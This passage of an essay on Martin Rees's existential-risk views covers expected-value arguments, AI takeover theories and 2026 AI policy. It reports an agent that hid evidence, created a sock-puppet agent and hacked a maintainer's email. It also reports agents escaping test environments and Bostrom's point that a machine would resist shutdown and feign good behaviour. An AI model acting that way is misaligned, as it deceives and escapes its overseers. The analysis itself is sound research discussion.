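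Bostrom replies that preventing existential catastrophe is "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends. This weakens the conclusion but doesn't identify an error in the calculation. Another response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but small risks add up. A million experiments a year, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, would together produce a risk of nearly 10 per cent per century. Rees can fairly say that his figure is large enough to matter and that his argument requires only the modest estimate of 10¹⁶ lives. He still has to explain when we should stop multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of lives.

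Rees's limit is also difficult to apply in practice, because humanity already lives with a higher risk than he would accept. According to the Sunday Times interview on CSER's site, Rees does not worry much about asteroids because the odds are "very long indeed". Kent's figures imply that the chance of an asteroid wiping us out is between one in ten million and one in a million per century. That is 100 to 1,000 times Rees's limit, if the limit applies to a century. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that all natural risks together come to one in 10,000 per century.

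The natural reply is that Rees meant risks we choose to add. Kent defends this distinction by arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies of something anyway. He also responds to the complaint that very strict limits are "impossibly Utopian" and would halt science. He says that more theoretical work before the Brookhaven experiments could have tightened the limits a great deal, and that society may have to accept some delays.

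That reply fails when a technology both adds and removes risk. A system for deflecting asteroids could save humanity from an impact, but someone might also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth, and Ord fears that this danger would be larger. If he is wrong and the system would lower the total risk, a strict one-in-a-billion rule would still forbid it. The immense future that Rees invokes could be lost with or without the technology, so a sensible policy should compare the total risk in each case. His threshold makes better sense for experiments that offer no protection against other dangers.

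### Thorstad's result

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future lives count and that expected value is the right measure, but he argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction makes preventing it less valuable than people suppose.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

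v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

If a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent, and removing it entirely is worth one century. Harris explains the intuition in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper. If the risk is high, the future that is saved will probably be short, and if the risk is low, halving it removes very little.

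The same model gives a price for Rees's one in a billion. Adding a one-off risk of that size costs a billionth of v/r. If a century contains eight billion lives, the expected loss is 40 lives when r is 20 per cent and 8,000 when r is 0.1 per cent. To reach the ten million that follows from Bostrom's estimate, humanity would have to expect more than a million centuries, and r would have to be around one in a million. A dangerous world and an immense expected future do not fit together in this model. (Rees's 50 per cent for a severe setback is no guide to r.)

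Thorstad tries several ways to justify the larger figure. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth only half the value of the present century, and if it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth four and a half times that value. Even a policy that cut the risk by 10 per cent in every future century would gain only five-ninths of a century's value in the original model.

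The answer would change if risk fell steeply, as in the time-of-perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards, the same 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent, the cut is worth 160. But the dangerous period has to be short. If it lasts 20 centuries, the value of the cut in the first case falls from 16 centuries to 0.4, because humanity will probably not survive long enough to reach the safer period.

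Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Humanity may become wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how wisdom would cut the risk many times over. He considers one of the best arguments to be that richer societies may spend more on safety. But the economic model behind that argument treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but much less against an engineered disease that travellers could carry with them, at least until people live many light years apart. He leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period.

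His critics answer that the hypothesis need not be probable. According to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the expected future stays vast unless the chance of reducing the risk to almost nothing is itself tiny. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a two-century time of perils will be followed by a risk of one in ten million per century, the 10 per cent cut is worth about 1,600 centuries. This is a strong reply, since it is hard to be 99 per cent sure about the distant future, and a 1 per cent chance is too large to dismiss as fanaticism. But it makes the case for Rees's threshold depend on an unlikely scenario that he never mentioned.

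The talk does little to answer this question. If this is the first century in which one species can determine the planet's future, it may not be the last. Rees's explanation of the danger suggests that the risk will rise, since he said that as science offers more power, "the downside gets scarier too". If that continues, the next century will be more dangerous than this one, and every advance will make the billions of years he wants to protect less likely.

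## What the talk said about AI and what Rees has said since

Rees spent about twelve seconds of the talk on machines. After discussing environmental extremists, he said that by 2050 other science-fiction nightmares "may transition to reality". He named two, "dumb robots going rogue" and a network that develops "a mind of its own" and threatens us all. He did not explain how either would happen or give a probability for either. The 50 per cent chance he gave of a severe setback came half a minute later and covers dangers of every kind.

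The two nightmares involve nearly opposite dangers, a dumb robot that understands too little and a network with a mind of its own that understands a great deal. An automated gun might misread its sensors, fire at the wrong people and keep firing because nothing in its program can recognise the mistake. Engineers can predict what such a machine will do next and cut its power, and a more capable version would probably be safer. The network might detect and block a plan to shut it down, and every improvement in its abilities would make it harder to stop.

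Rees's maxim that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable applies mainly to the danger of a network with its own aims. Machines have often malfunctioned, so past failures can be used to estimate how often they fail. In 2014 there was no record of a network with its own aims, and people tend to dismiss what they cannot remember happening. The maxim is a reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely, since many unfamiliar things are also improbable. Estimating the probability would require an argument about how such a network would behave, and Rees did not offer one in the talk.

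### His other remarks in 2014

Rees said more about AI in the World Economic Forum interview in January 2014. He began with climate change, cyber-attacks and communications failures, then "more speculatively" mentioned home-made viruses and an artificial intelligence smarter than we are. He said his new centre would separate the risks worth thinking about from those that belong in science fiction, but he didn't say which group he expected AI to be in.

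*Existential Risks*, a paper Rees wrote in May for a conference at the Vatican, is more explicit. It repeats the two nightmares and puts a third between them, a supercomputer whose analytical powers would let its controller dominate international finance. The danger in that case comes from the person controlling the computer. Rees expected autonomous robots to change society deeply by the end of the century, and hoped that they would remain "idiot savants", brilliant at some tasks and helpless at others.

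Rees doubted that we could count on this, and cited the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans need to make. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people could design a better machine, and so on. Rees added that such machines could design robotic factories and physically transform the world.

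Rees gave his fullest account in the November lecture, *The world in 2050 and beyond* (Rees, 2014). He imagined a "hyper-computer" that infiltrated the internet and the everyday devices connected to it, and so manipulated the rest of the world. Its goals might be "utterly orthogonal to human wishes", or it might treat humans as an encumbrance. This at least outlines a mechanism, but he discussed it under trends beyond 2050, which is later than the date in the talk.

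He also reported that experts disagreed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, thought the field already needed guidelines for responsible innovation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the worries were misguided and too remote to matter, and the philosopher John Searle rejected the idea that a machine could have a mind. Rees did not take sides. A few weeks later he repeated the passage about the hyper-computer, almost word for word, in his answer to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015).

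Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, supplies the argument that Rees left out. Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a system that is extremely good at getting results could have almost any aim. He adds that the same intermediate steps are useful for most aims. A machine built only to make paper clips would have reason to gather resources, stay switched on and stop people from changing its aim. It would also have reason to behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so good behaviour during testing would be little evidence that it was safe.

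This argument does not require AI to be malicious or conscious, so Searle's objection does not apply. A chess program plans ahead and blocks its opponent's moves whether or not it has a mind. The argument does assume that advanced AI will pursue aims persistently and across many situations, which critics of AI-takeover scenarios dispute. Rees wrote an endorsement for the book's cover, saying that people who dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction may think again after reading it.

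### Sceptical about takeover, open to successors

His later remarks on AI are more measured. In November 2024 he recorded a short video for the research-software company Digital Science. Kundu's *Professor Lord Martin Rees on artificial intelligence* reports that he thought AI was overhyped and said we should worry about things going wrong rather than about a superintelligence taking over. He expected rapid progress that would then level off, as it had in other fields. The first Moon landing came only twelve years after Sputnik, but human space flight has advanced little since. Commercial aircraft went from the first transatlantic flight to the jumbo jet in fifty years and have barely changed since.

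These comparisons show that a technology can stall, but not when. Crewed space flight slowed after the United States won the race to the Moon and governments cut funding, whereas companies are still spending more on AI each year. Two years after the video, AI progress had not levelled off. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that in November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

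Rees was blunter in 2025 on the podcast Keen On America, which had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton the day before. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is the best-known scientist to warn that AI could escape human control. The host's notes quote Rees as "very skeptical" of such scenarios. He was more afraid of engineered pathogens and of our dependence on the global networks behind electricity and the internet. He thought society could collapse within "two or three days" if an attack or a fault brought those networks down.

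So the network that worried Rees in 2025 was one that could not think for itself. This was more a return to the opening of the TED talk, where he had warned of network breakdowns that cascade around the world, than a change of view. He also told the podcast that the prospect of a catastrophe in the next ten or twenty years was "perhaps higher than it's ever been".

Rees sounds very different when he talks about the distant future. His August 2025 interview with The Trajectory is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, which is his answer to the question of machine successors. According to the host's summary, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that will build successors of their own. He thinks the true tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, rather than losing our species as such, the summary says.

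Rees said in Vancouver that he couldn't believe humans were "the end of the story". In *Curtains For Us All?*, he imagined settlers on Mars who redesign themselves and perhaps download themselves into machines, and whose descendants may be "electronic rather than organic". In his Scientific American article on why most aliens may be artificial intelligences, he suggested that human intelligence may be only a brief phase.

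This matters for the talk's argument that extinction would be incomparably worse than other disasters because it would end the post-human future. If conscious machines replaced us and flourished, that future would go ahead without us. By Rees's reasoning, the worst AI takeover would therefore be one by machines that aren't conscious, since they could fill the galaxy with activity that nobody experiences.

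There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so we could step aside for something that only appears to be conscious. Consciousness also wouldn't be enough to justify stepping aside, because a conscious machine could be cruel. Unlike stepping aside, a takeover is by definition against humanity's will. Most of the eight billion people alive would presumably object even if the new rulers were worthy.

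Rees does not seem to have commented publicly on the events of 2026, when alarm about AI spread through the Royal Society, which he once led. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who belong to the society wrote to its president. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported that they expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of development, and that almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. Green, one of the mathematicians, explained in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) that they could see the speed of progress for themselves and did not depend on the companies' publicity. Rees is an astronomer, so a letter organised among mathematicians is little evidence of his own view.

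### The case for expecting a takeover

Hinton and Christiano put the opposite view in Toronto that November. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

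Hinton's argument, like Bostrom's, starts from the point that being intelligent is very different from wanting what we want. Training on human ratings doesn't ensure that a system wants what we want, because it rewards answers that people like, and a system can earn high ratings by only seeming to help. People can penalise that pretence only while they can check the work, which they can't do once a system is much more intelligent than they are. Hinton compared the supervisor to a five-year-old in charge of a very tough adult, and noted that there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

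Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had a challenge to complete and posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters report.

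Rees could fairly call these cases examples of things going wrong. People gave the agent in Christiano's story its task, and nothing in Field's account suggests that it sought power once the task was over. But it was not a dumb robot either. It met a human obstacle and found a way round it, which is the behaviour that would make a more capable system hard to stop. An AI could take over by pursuing an ordinary assignment by any means available, without any strange ambition of its own.

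The disagreement is therefore about whether capable systems will keep pursuing their aims when people try to correct them, or will mainly break down and serve the wrong people. Evidence from the companies is mildly reassuring so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment in its models (aims at odds with those their makers intended). It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

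METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than any safety gained from safeguards or training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but its reasoning is awkward for sceptics, because reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens as new models become more capable.

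A second review bears on Good's argument about machines that design better machines. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for it.

Recent evidence also supports Rees's own fears. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. That failure did not require a machine with a mind of its own. In a May 2026 post reprinted by DebateUS, economists at the International Monetary Fund warned that AI is strengthening cyber-attacks on a financial system whose firms share the same software,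 cloud services and payment networks, and that extreme losses could disrupt whole markets. Both reports show that society is exposed to misuse and failure, though neither describes a catastrophe.

The two sets of dangers can be real at once, and Rees's scepticism matters less than it seems to. In a podcast a few days after the Toronto lecture, Christiano put the risk of takeover in the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said that he spoke as a private citizen. Ten per cent is a hundred million times the one-in-a-billion risk that Rees would refuse. A sceptic who thought Christiano's estimate 10,000 times too high would still put the risk at one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times Rees's limit. Unless Rees thinks our successors would probably be worthy, his own rule requires him to take the danger seriously.

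### Will it be done somewhere, whatever the rules?

Right after the sentence about machines, Rees doubted that regulation would work, because in competitive global industries "anything that can be done will be done somewhere". He later applied this claim mostly to other fields. He made it about biotechnology in the November lecture, and in Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018) he said it worried him "particularly about bio and cyber".

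Taken literally, the statement leaves no room for policy. Two months before the talk, a World Economic Forum interviewer asked Rees whether catastrophe was only a matter of time once many people could cause one. He was more hopeful then, calling that "an unduly fatalistic attitude" and saying that we can greatly reduce risks, though not to zero.

Events in 2026 support the January answer better than the March one, at least for the largest models. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US government used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned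 on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request.

No drug law has ever emptied the market in this way. Drugs come from many small producers, whereas the most advanced AI comes from a few companies that have enormous data centres and are easy to locate. In this respect, advanced AI is more like nuclear weapons than like the biotechnology Rees had in mind.

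But these controls mainly restrict the release of models. Anthropic still had its models during the weeks when customers could not use them, and some lawyers argue that the European law's exemption for research covers the testing in which agents escaped. Competition also works as Rees described. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

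Open-weight models are the best evidence for his claim. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. No regulator can recall the copies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A government that holds back an American model may therefore gain only about three months before something similar is available everywhere.

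A delay can still help if people use it to build defences, but three months is short. Christiano thinks AI companies may need six to twelve months just to secure their systems against theft. He wants them to stop improving their training methods until their systems are secure, because a rival could steal the methods and race ahead. He believes a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, though he admits few share his view.

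Makers of open models have tried to limit what their models can do, with modest effects so far. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyber-attacks from Kimi's training, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That was still well above the previous version's score of 33 per cent.
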